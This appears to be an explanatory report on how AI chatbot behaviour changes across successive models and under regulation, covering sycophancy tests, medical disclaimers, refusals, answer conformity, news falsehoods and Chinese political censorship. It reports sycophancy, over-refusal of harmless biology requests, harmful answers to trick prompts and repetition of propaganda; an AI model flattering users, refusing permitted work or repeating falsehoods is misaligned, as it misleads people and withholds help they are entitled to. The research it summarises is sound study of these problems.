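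A test from September 2026 still found plenty of sycophancy. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user press a model for support over five messages, for example to approve an unfair complaint about a colleague. A model failed if it gave way without new evidence or praised the user too much. The eight models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the 390 scenarios, and five failed roughly half or more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was near the low end at 27.4%. The scenarios were built to provoke sycophancy, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, and the test did not include GPT-4o.

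The same experiment helps explain why corrections are unpopular. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. But in 110 other scenarios, which tested whether it responded properly to what users said about their feelings and circumstances, failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. The accuracy instruction made all eight models colder, five of them significantly. A third prompt, which also asked for warmth, cut Astra's sycophancy failures to 8.2% without making it colder. They had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that a company can remove much of the flattery and keep the warmth if it measures both.

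In 94% of cases the sycophantic passage came after the model's first reply, so a launch test that asks a single question would miss most of them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that uses longer conversations. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations and replaces the old model's reply with one from the candidate model. The method's estimates of how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

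This method could reveal sudden sycophancy that no one had thought to test for, if a person or program recognised it in the answers. It is less suited to flattery that builds up over a conversation, because the candidate model writes only one reply and the older model wrote all the earlier replies. OpenAI used the method for a launch, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports forecasts for disallowed content such as harassment and sexual material, but not for sycophancy.

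In its launch documents, OpenAI also compares each model mainly with the previous one, which makes gradual change easy to miss. On difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors, the share of acceptable answers fell from 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 90.8%, 84.5% and finally 81.0% for GPT-5.5 Instant. The last drop was not statistically significant, so OpenAI describes the new model as comparable to its predecessor in this category. The decline may be due to chance. With eight categories and no real trend, there is roughly a 30% probability that at least one would fall three times in a row. Comparing the first and last models directly would have tested the whole drop of 11 percentage points.

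## Which behaviours have changed across companies' successive models?

OpenAI's launch documents mostly compare a model with the one before it, but outside researchers have put the same questions to models from several years and companies. They found that medical disclaimers have become rarer in most lines of models, while refusals have fallen on some subjects and risen on others. At some companies, though not all, models have also become more likely to give the same answers as other companies' models.

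### Medical disclaimers

Sharma and colleagues found that the average rate of disclaimers in language models' answers to medical questions fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 models 500 questions, three times each. The questions came from what people type into search engines and health websites, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results.

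These averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2024 average depends heavily on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had a rate of 57.2%. If the average weights that year's nine models equally, the other eight averaged about 1.3%, so most new models had almost stopped giving disclaimers a year earlier than the averages suggest. All the tests took place in 2025, and the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, that OpenAI served in 2025 may differ from the one people used in 2022. The decline is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but that result comes from fitting a line to just four yearly averages.

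Comparing models from the same company gives better evidence, because the result does not depend on which companies released models in a given year. At OpenAI, the rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. Three Anthropic models had rates of 7.3%, 2.5% and 1.8%. The rate fell from 6% to zero for xAI's Grok and from 57.2% to 2.1% for Google's Flash models.

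Disclaimers declined less uniformly for medical images. Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, still included disclaimers in its responses to 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Its rate for X-rays was up from 54.1% in the previous version. The 2025 average must exclude this model, since including it would give about 10%.

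A later audit found no clear pattern by generation. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models 19 descriptions of people with conditions such as depression or insomnia, each written from the viewpoint of a clinician, a relative or the patient. They asked what the model would recommend and collected 35,055 answers. Of these, 11% contained a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified. Twenty-one models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%.

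The table shows the share of answers to patients that carried a disclaimer, for models from six of the eight developers.

| Developer | Older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 12%, GPT-4.1 5%, GPT-5 0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 31%, 3.5 Flash 2%, 3.6 Flash 3%, 3.7 Flash 1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 56%, Grok 4.5 50%, Grok 4.6 40% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-8B 8%, Qwen 3.5 Plus 91%, Qwen 3.7 Plus 51%, Qwen 3.8 Max 4% |
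| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 27%, Kimi K3 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 2%, Opus 4.6 4%, Opus 4.8 5%, Opus 5 3% |

Several of these lines fell, but Alibaba's rose steeply at first, and Anthropic's stayed within a few points of zero. Differences of a few points mean little, because the model that labelled the answers disagreed with human coders 8% of the time.

The two studies' results are not directly comparable, so the later figure of 11% does not show a recovery from the earlier 1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in both. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but Flathers and colleagues found them in only 4% to 24%, depending on who was asking. The questions or the method of counting must therefore strongly affect the results. One study used short search queries and looked for set phrases, while the other used detailed cases and had a language model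 judge the answers. The averages also depend on which models each team included. Qwen 3.5 Plus alone accounts for 2.2 of the 11 percentage points.

Disclaimers may have declined because models became more accurate. The correlation between accuracy and disclaimers was −0.64 across three image types, but only mammograms showed a significant correlation on their own. Even an accurate model is not a licensed doctor, so someone, or some training process, would still have to treat accuracy as a reason to drop the disclaimer.

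Market demand for fewer caveats is plausible too, but it doesn't explain why only one kind of caveat disappeared. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, 85% of answers recommended consulting a professional. For patients, the rate was 94% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although disclaimers fell from 12% to zero between the same two models. If users simply disliked caution, both should have declined. Users may find a referral useful and a disclaimer pointless, in which case satisfaction scores could separate the two. A company could just as easily have told its trainers to keep one and drop the other. (The referral figures are rough, because human coders agreed on only 77% of answers about whether they contained one.)

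The companies published their statements against caveats too late to establish that company policy caused the drop in disclaimers. Shared training data could also have spread the change, since other models' recent answers would contain few disclaimers for a new model to learn from. The later audit contains no evidence that favours either explanation.

### Refusals

Companies have more reason to monitor refusals than disclaimers, because customers notice when a model won't help. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) observe in *RefusalBench* that leading developers now compete on how rarely their models refuse harmless requests. Meta's program for predicting users' heart-emoji reactions also gave lower scores to refusals, including justified ones. If these pressures dominated, refusals would fall everywhere.

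Outright refusals of harmful requests have become less common in some companies' newer models. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had 26 specialists write 726 prompts meant to trick models into helping with illegal or unethical acts or spreading disinformation. Half of the prompts included an image. The researchers sent the same prompts to four models and later to a newer model from each of the same companies, and people rated how harmful the answers were. Outright refusals fell sharply from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5. They fell slightly in Mistral's Pixtral models and rose slightly in Alibaba's Qwen models.

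OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models refused less often than their older ones but gave more harmful answers. The share of prompts that drew a harmful answer rose from 19% to 27% for GPT and from 9% to 19% for Claude, while it fell from 62% to 55% for Pixtral and from 39% to 34% for Qwen. The paper also gives a second set of rates for the older models that conflicts with the first. By those rates, GPT and Claude still got worse and Pixtral still improved, but Qwen hardly changed. Different people rated the two rounds. Stricter raters in the second round could explain the rise for GPT and Claude, but they would also have pushed up Pixtral's rate, which fell.

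Greater accuracy is a poor explanation for these falls. A model that got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones would refuse less overall but would not answer more of the harmful ones. The results fit a shift towards helpfulness at OpenAI and Anthropic, whether their staff chose it or their measures of user satisfaction rewarded it. Two models per company are too few to show a trend. Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large also differ in size, and the two Qwen models were different kinds of product.

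Weidener and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction. They wrote 141 requests for help with computational protein design, in sets of three. Each set applied the same task to a protein from a human, one from a dangerous germ, and one from a toxin or organism that the US government strictly controls. They sent every request five times to each of 19 models, including three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and counted a request as refused if most attempts failed.

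Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 refused the same requests. Opus 4.7 refused all of these and 23 more. Twenty-one of the 23 concerned ordinary human proteins with no known risk. Among requests about such proteins, the share of attempts that ended in refusal rose from 33% to 77%. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 already refused every request in the most dangerous group, so Opus 4.7 could not improve there.

This looks more like a single tightening than a gradual trend, and it may not have involved the model's weights. Of the Claude refusals, 99.8% cited safety policy, and they seemed to follow a few standard templates. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 refused almost identical shares of the harmless requests, between 32% and 33%. Rewording the system prompt made little difference. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the refusals to Anthropic's service as a whole, which may include a separate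 filter. If so, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic deliberately tightened its protection against biological weapons, and the refusals of harmless requests were a side effect. Market demand would have favoured fewer refusals, because an automated research program stops working when its model refuses a step.

Anthropic's models refused fewer trick prompts in one comparison and more biology requests in another. "Refusal" covers many separate behaviours, so a company can reduce one kind of refusal while increasing another.

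Some behaviours have persisted across a company's successive models. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, most of them several years old. On a set of statements about social groups, Meta's Llama 2 models refused 6.6% of harmless prompts and its Llama 3.1 models refused 8.6%, while Alibaba's Qwen models refused very few in every generation. On a different test, Llama 3 refused 11.1% of harmless requests and Qwen 2.5 refused 0.8%.

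Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a company's goals in the later stages of training shape refusals more than the model's size or design does. The difference between families was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusing harmless prompts and 0.14 for answering harmful ones) because there were too few generations per company. Still, one would expect the difference to persist if new models inherit their developers' training data and methods. Its persistence also counts against a strong common market pressure, which should have brought the two companies' refusal rates closer together.

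### Refusing to rate pseudo-science

Models sometimes refuse a question by rejecting its terms. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of three statements from 0 to 100. One was standard evolutionary theory and another was a discredited theory of inheritance. The third used real biological concepts to argue that ethnic groups have "genetic interests" that migration threatens. This claim is popular on the far right, but mainstream biologists reject it.

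Only two models refused to rate this claim. On Anthropic's website, Claude Opus 4.1 declined in all 15 attempts, explaining that a number would lend the claim scientific credibility. GPT-5.1 Chat, tested through OpenAI's developer service, declined in 6 of 20 attempts in November 2025 and 3 of 20 in February 2026. Scarso and colleagues report that the next version of each model refused less often. They consider this a loss because they regard refusing as the most defensible answer.

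The evidence that newer models refuse less often is limited. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the claim 15 out of 100 without refusing, but it was tested only through the developer service, where Opus 4.1 hadn't refused either. The first like-for-like comparison is with Opus 4.6, which scored the claim 15 on the website. In February, GPT-5.2 Chat refused in none of 20 attempts, while the older GPT model refused in three of 20. If those three refusals had fallen at random among the 40 attempts, all three would have landed on the older model about 12% of the time, so the difference could be due to chance.

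A model can also stop refusing to answer without becoming more accepting of the claim. Through the developer service, Claude's score fell from 25 for Opus 4.1 to 15 for Opus 4.5, so the newer model was more dismissive. The average for GPT rose from about 17 to 24.5. The refusals could have disappeared as a side effect of training models to follow instructions about the format of an answer, since a request for a number leaves no room for an objection, or because users prefer direct answers. The companies published nothing about either change that would help decide between these explanations.

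One far-right claim is also a poor measure of political slant. A company might train its model to reject racist pseudo-science without changing its answers about taxes or gun laws. To detect a shift in slant, researchers would need to put a balanced set of political questions to successive versions through the same interface. They would also need to count refusals separately from opinions, because a model that starts answering questions it used to decline could otherwise seem to have changed its politics. Parikh, a researcher at Cornell Tech, cites work by Santurkar and colleagues which found that models' opinions cluster around those of one demographic group. That work measured slant at a single point in time, so it does not show whether the clustering is stable, growing or shrinking.

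### Answering more questions about the news

Refusals have fallen most clearly on questions about current events. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims that are spreading online. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots declined to answer 31% of these questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

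The same results can also be read as progress, because the failure rate in NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025), which counts non-answers as well as repeated falsehoods, fell from 49% to 35%. The share of responses that correctly rejected the false claim therefore rose from 51% in the first audit to 65% in the second. The whole increase in repeated falsehoods could have come from questions that chatbots used to decline. This would be the case if they now got 55% of those questions wrong and did as well as before on the rest.

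It is uncertain whether chatbots are repeating more falsehoods over the long run. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, put the rate at 28% in June 2025. It was 20% in July and 35% in August. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July's rate was low because there was less breaking news, so fact-checkers could keep up. The rate was just over 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). Each audit uses new claims, so a change in the rate may reflect harder questions. Non-answers fell more steadily, from 31% to 12% in June 2025, 5% in July and zero in August.

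Results for individual chatbots are even less certain. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity repeated none of the tested false claims in August 2024 but almost half of them a year later, and that Claude repeated 10% in the later audit. The Decoder gives Gemini's rate as 16.67%, which would be 5 answers out of 30. With so few questions, a handful of difficult ones can change a chatbot's score considerably.

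Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that companies updated their chatbots to answer more questions instead of declining, and gave them access to the web. Both changes made the products more useful. NewsGuard argues that web search also exposed the chatbots to propaganda sites, whose claims they then repeated. If so, the extra falsehoods were a side effect of changes that customer demand gave every company good reason to make. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in such findings, since it supplies data that AI companies use to prevent these errors.

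In August 2026, NPR ran a different test with NewsGuard, in which chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). This is an encouraging result for the chatbots of 2026, but it does not show that they had improved, because the questions were different.

### Giving the same answer as everyone else

Questions with no correct answer offer another way to study change, because greater accuracy cannot explain the results. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts that each asked for one word, such as the name of a tree, a tool or a painter. Most models answered each prompt eight times. Models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool. When asked just to pick a word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

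Parikh measures how unusual a model's answers are by comparing them with those of all the other models. The score of an answer *a*, in bits, is

*s*(*a*) = −log₂ [ (*n* + 1) / (*N* + *V*) ]

Here *n* is how often the other models gave that answer, *N* is the total number of answers they gave in the category, and *V* is the number of different answers. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers, 797 of them "oak", and there were eight different trees in all. Then "oak" scores 0.07 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7 bits. A model's overall score is its average across all categories. A one-bit drop in the overall score means the model's answers are, on average, twice as common among other models.

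Within six major developers' model lines, newer models tended to score lower, meaning they were more conformist (correlation with release order −0.27, p = 0.042). Google's Gemini changed the most, falling from 2.11 bits for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. GPT, Grok and Qwen also became more conformist. Claude did too at first, and Opus 4.5 had the lowest score of all 105 models, at 1.00. Several later Claude models scored higher again, with Sonnet 5.5 reaching 1.98. DeepSeek's scores rose and fell.

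The general trend mostly disappears when models are compared only with others of similar size. The correlation then weakens to −0.12, which could easily be chance (p = 0.42). Excluding Claude restores a significant trend, but Parikh decided to exclude it only after seeing the results. The safest conclusion is that four companies' models became more conformist and the industry as a whole shows no clear trend.

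Customers are unlikely to choose a chatbot because it says "oak", but selection could still favour conformity indirectly. Parikh cites research by Jiang and colleagues showing that reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, give higher ratings to the most common responses. But the published training stages of three open models suggest that training on preferences has less effect than training on example answers. OLMo 3.1 32B's score fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after training on example answers, then to 2.18 after training on preferences and 2.15 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

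Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. Before that stage, the underlying models already ranked the most popular answer first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories. Much of the conformity therefore probably comes from the text they all learn from, and training on examples then reinforces it.

Training on example answers can also introduce a habit. Before this stage, OLMo 3.1 32B never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts. Afterwards it did so 14% of the time, and preference training and reinforcement learning then cut the rate to 2%. The example answers included a simulated tool for generating random words, which returned "serendipity" most often. This is only a correlation, but it shows how a detail in one dataset might become a habit in every model trained on it, even if no company or customer wanted it.

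A model's settings also affect its score. Among 25 models that let users switch off step-by-step reasoning, the average score was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning off. A company could therefore make its chatbot more conventional by turning reasoning on by default, without retraining the model.

### When competitors change in the same direction

Disclaimers in answers to medical questions became less common in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. An accident at one company, such as a badly designed reward signal, is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, unless the other companies copied the result. The shared decline does not show that the market caused it, however. These companies have many of the same customers, but they also train their models on much of the same public text, read the same research and can train on each other's outputs.

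The declines in four companies' disclaimer rates may not be four independent pieces of evidence. If each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all four would fall one time in 16. But if three of the companies had trained their models on answers from the fourth, there would be only one independent change, with a one in two chance of being a fall. The companies also started from very different levels. Grok's disclaimer rate could fall by at most six points, so its decline to zero is much weaker evidence about the strength of any pressure than Google's fall of 55 points.

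In 2026, Grok 4.6 included a disclaimer in 40% of its answers to patients, while GPT-5.6 Sol included none. If customers strongly disliked disclaimers, xAI would have had a reason to remove them faster. Customers may not care much, or xAI's policy or training data may keep the disclaimers in place.

Market pressure and deliberate decisions can also work together. NewsGuard recorded no non-answers in August 2025, so all ten chatbots it tested had stopped declining questions about the news. Each company could have chosen this deliberately, because a chatbot that discusses current news is more useful than one that won't. Hendrycks would call this selection and Boudry would stress the human decisions, but on either account chatbots could have come to repeat more propaganda without anyone wanting that.

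## How do laws and regulators change what AI systems do?

Laws can change the answers people get from chatbots in three ways. A company may change a behaviour because a rule requires it, which is compliance. A court or regulator may force a product off the market. Or the risk of fines and lawsuits, called legal exposure, may influence many small choices within a company that together produce a trend. Only legal exposure produces behavioural drift in the full sense, because compliance involves a decision about the behaviour, and a withdrawal changes which systems people can use without changing how any of them answers. Most documented cases are compliance or withdrawals, and the evidence that legal exposure has caused a trend is indirect.

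### How legal exposure could cause a trend

If the law punishes harmful answers but not needless refusals, companies have a reason to make their AI systems refuse too often. Suppose a company earns one cent by answering a borderline question and would lose $1 million in a lawsuit if the answer caused harm. It does better by refusing whenever the chance of a lawsuit is above one in 100 million, even though almost all the answers would be harmless. That threshold rises if refusals drive customers away.

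A trend can appear without anyone making this calculation. For example, a company's lawyers might veto only the riskiest of every ten candidate updates, the one most likely to end in court, and the company might choose among the other nine on unrelated grounds. The vetoed candidate is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for legal risk, so the other nine average 1.54 ÷ 9 = 0.17 below it. If each new set of candidates varies around the last update chosen, legal risk falls by 1.7 standard deviations over ten rounds. If the chatbot's willingness to talk about suicide has a correlation of 0.5 with legal risk, it also falls, by almost 0.9 standard deviations, although nobody decided that the chatbot should avoid the subject.

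Other pressures sometimes outweigh legal risk. Medical disclaimers are an easy precaution against lawsuits, yet they almost disappeared from many companies' models between 2022 and 2025.

### Replika after the Italian order

Replika's users can set up their AI companion as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against the app's American maker, Luka. *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) objected that the app did not check users' ages and gave children wholly unsuitable replies. It restricted Luka's use of personal data from people in Italy, but did not require the company to change the chatbot's answers.

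Luka blocked the app in Italy. In early February it also removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and chatbots that had previously taken part began to answer "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the Italian action. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) reports a denial from Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, who said that neither the ban nor investors had influenced the decision, and that the company wanted to set its own safety and ethical standards.

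Luka could have had financial reasons either to keep sexual content or to remove it. Replika's former head of AI told Tong that the company had emphasized sexual content once it saw that this could boost subscriptions, though Kuyda disputed that it had lured users with promises of sex. But many large investors avoid anything close to pornography. Character.AI, another chatbot company, raised more than $200 million soon after it had, by Tong's account, removed pornographic content from its app. Character.AI replied that it had never supported such content.

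Replika's users protested, and on 24 March Kuyda announced a partial reversal. Only customers who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the old version. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023) quotes Kuyda's estimate that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. She gave the estimate the day after the announcement, so it may be a poor guide to how many eventually did.

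A week after restoring the feature, Luka wrote to the Garante asking it to lift the restriction. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) records that Luka listed, among its responses to the order, that it now limited sexual conversations to users active on 1 February. Luka was presenting as a safeguard the same arrangement it had presented to customers as a concession. The letter makes Kuyda's denial harder to accept, but does not disprove it, because Luka may have been citing a decision it had already made for other reasons. In June Luka promised that users in Italy would get no sexual conversations once the service returned.

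All these changes were deliberate, so none of them is drift. But Luka also told the Garante that it refined its model using reactions such as "like" and "love", a method Meta and OpenAI later adopted. Such training could in principle work against a restriction the company introduced for legal reasons.

Regulators may also get less than they ask for. The Garante's *AI*, a press release from May 2025, announced a €5 million fine against Luka and reported that its app's age checks still had several faults. The Garante had first objected to the lack of age checks more than two years earlier.

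### Companion chatbots and children

California approved its first rules for companion chatbots in October 2025, in SB 243. New York had passed similar rules earlier that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

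Companies must have a procedure to keep these chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Because these extra duties depend on what the company knows, a company that checks ages carefully will owe them to more users than one that doesn't ask.

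Some of these requirements are specific, such as a reminder every three hours, which is a feature somebody decides to build. But "reasonable measures" is vague, and people harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 10,000 users each had a claim over one violation, the company would owe at least $10 million. That gives its staff a reason to prefer cautious versions even where the law does not clearly require them.

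From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. These figures alone will not show whether chatbots have become more cautious, because referrals would also rise if more people used the chatbots or more users were in distress.

Lawsuits had already begun to change products. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. A year later the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025, citing news reports and questions from regulators. SB 243, signed two weeks before the announcement, does not require such a ban. One would expect a company facing large and uncertain penalties to go beyond the law, but Character.AI did so in one public decision.

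In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who had died that April sued OpenAI, and the next month the company introduced parental controls. Sam Altman's post *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) said that OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages. It said that ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them, even in creative writing, and that adults would have more freedom.

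OpenAI planned to divide users by age to handle opposing pressures. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He promised to relax the restrictions and to allow erotica for verified adults in December, but the company missed that date. Replika had similarly divided its customers, by the date they joined. In both cases an average over all users could stay level while the chatbot became stricter with one group and more permissive with another.

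### Broad powers and a forced withdrawal

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices without a law that lists which chatbot answers are unlawful. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Axios, 2026).

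Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027. The American and European inquiries are too recent for anyone to measure their effect on models' behaviour.

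A forced withdrawal takes effect much faster. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order that month had described government testing before release as voluntary.

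For nineteen days, people who relied on those two models had to use something else. The withdrawal could lead to drift if companies began to favour candidate updates that officials were less likely to object to. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because they don't know what officials look for. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

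### Federal purchasing and political answers

Governments can also influence AI through what they buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts, and it must be ideologically neutral, without favouring "dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If an agency ends a contract because the company broke these terms and failed to correct the problem, the company pays for removing the system.

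The order covers only federal purchases, and a company can meet many of the order's requirements with paperwork. It can satisfy the neutrality principle partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to request at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of the company's own bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

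Companies usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a change made for one large customer can reach the public. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, warned that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The order's vague wording could encourage companies to avoid anything an official might consider ideological.

So far, tests do not show a common shift. Before the order could have had much effect, *POW* (2025) found that later models from most companies leaned further left than earlier ones, but would also express a wider range of positions. In March 2026, *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed seven of eight models between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. The two studies used different tests, so comparing them cannot show whether models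 moved in the time between, but the order had clearly not made most models conservative.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) offers a better comparison because it tested successive models in the same way, measuring how consistent their tone and helpfulness were across pairs of politically opposed requests. OpenAI's average score fell from 64.7% for GPT-5, released two weeks after the order, to 43.0% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 57.2% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus's score rose from 44.4% for version 4.1 to 51.8% for version 4.7. Google's score fell from 62.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 56.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok's score rose from 50.5% to 67.5%, then fell to 48.4%.

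If the order had pushed every company towards even-handedness, most of these scores should have risen. The pressure may have been too weak, since federal contracts are only part of these companies' business, or companies may have improved on other tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic scored Claude at 94% on its own test of political even-handedness. This does not contradict the lower score from outside researchers, because the two tests measure different things. But a company that submits its own results can choose a test on which its model does well.

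### China's rules and what models refuse

China regulates political content directly. Its rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and require services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to the research institute CEIAS.

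Much of the resulting change is deliberate compliance. Pan and Xu recount in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the Chinese regulator ran a campaign in 2025 and afterwards reported that one company had stopped using questionable data sources and others had improved their filters for politically sensitive content.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the five American models refused less than 3% of the time. ChatGLM, a Chinese model tested in a version released before the rules took effect, refused 10% of the time. The three later Chinese models refused 32%, 36% and 60% of the time.

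That difference is consistent with the rules having an effect, but it rests on one earlier model from one company. Refusals also did not rise steadily afterwards, since DeepSeek refused less often in 2025 than BaiChuan did in 2023. Pan and Xu do not claim that regulation caused the refusals, but they show that weaker technology is an unlikely explanation, because the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive questions.

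Training data may also contribute to Chinese models' refusals, since China's internet has long been censored, but it probably isn't the only cause. If it were, each Chinese model should refuse far more in Chinese than in English, but Pan and Xu found that the differences between languages were modest compared with the gap between Chinese and American models. American models have also learned from Chinese state media. Fortune describes research in which several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from such media between 3% and nearly 10% of the time, yet the GPT models in Pan and Xu's test hardly ever refused.

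Other models' refusals depend heavily on the language of the question. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1 accurately answered all 32 sensitive questions in English, including ones about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. Missing data cannot explain these refusals, since the model gave the information in English. The pattern also appears outside China. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), two Russian models had very high refusal rates when asked in Russian about political figures, although the count included some replies in which a model merely lacked information about the person.

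General caution is another possible explanation, and two studies tested for it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared requests about 50 true claims critical of China with requests about harmless subjects. Ten of 19 models treated both kinds of request similarly, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests about the critical claims (83%) than with those about harmless subjects (70%). Political censorship, rather than caution about harm, accounted for part of the low compliance of the two Chinese companies' models.

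Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the more precise test, in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The four main Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. They were also more reluctant to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found the same priority in China's censorship of social media, which targets collective action more than criticism.

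The models also refused some requests that merely criticised the government, although they could tell criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests. Liu and colleagues point out that a company punished only for allowing too much has reason to block too much. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to providing evidence for legal exposure. It shows the excess caution that one-sided penalties should produce, but not how that caution arose. It could have come from many small choices or from one manager ordering a broad filter. The study also compares models at a single time, so it cannot show a trend.

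Liu and colleagues' broader comparison with American models was inconclusive. Chinese models' extra refusals were 18 percentage points more concentrated on political requests, but a gap that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The experiment that changed only the country is more reliable because it compares each model with itself.

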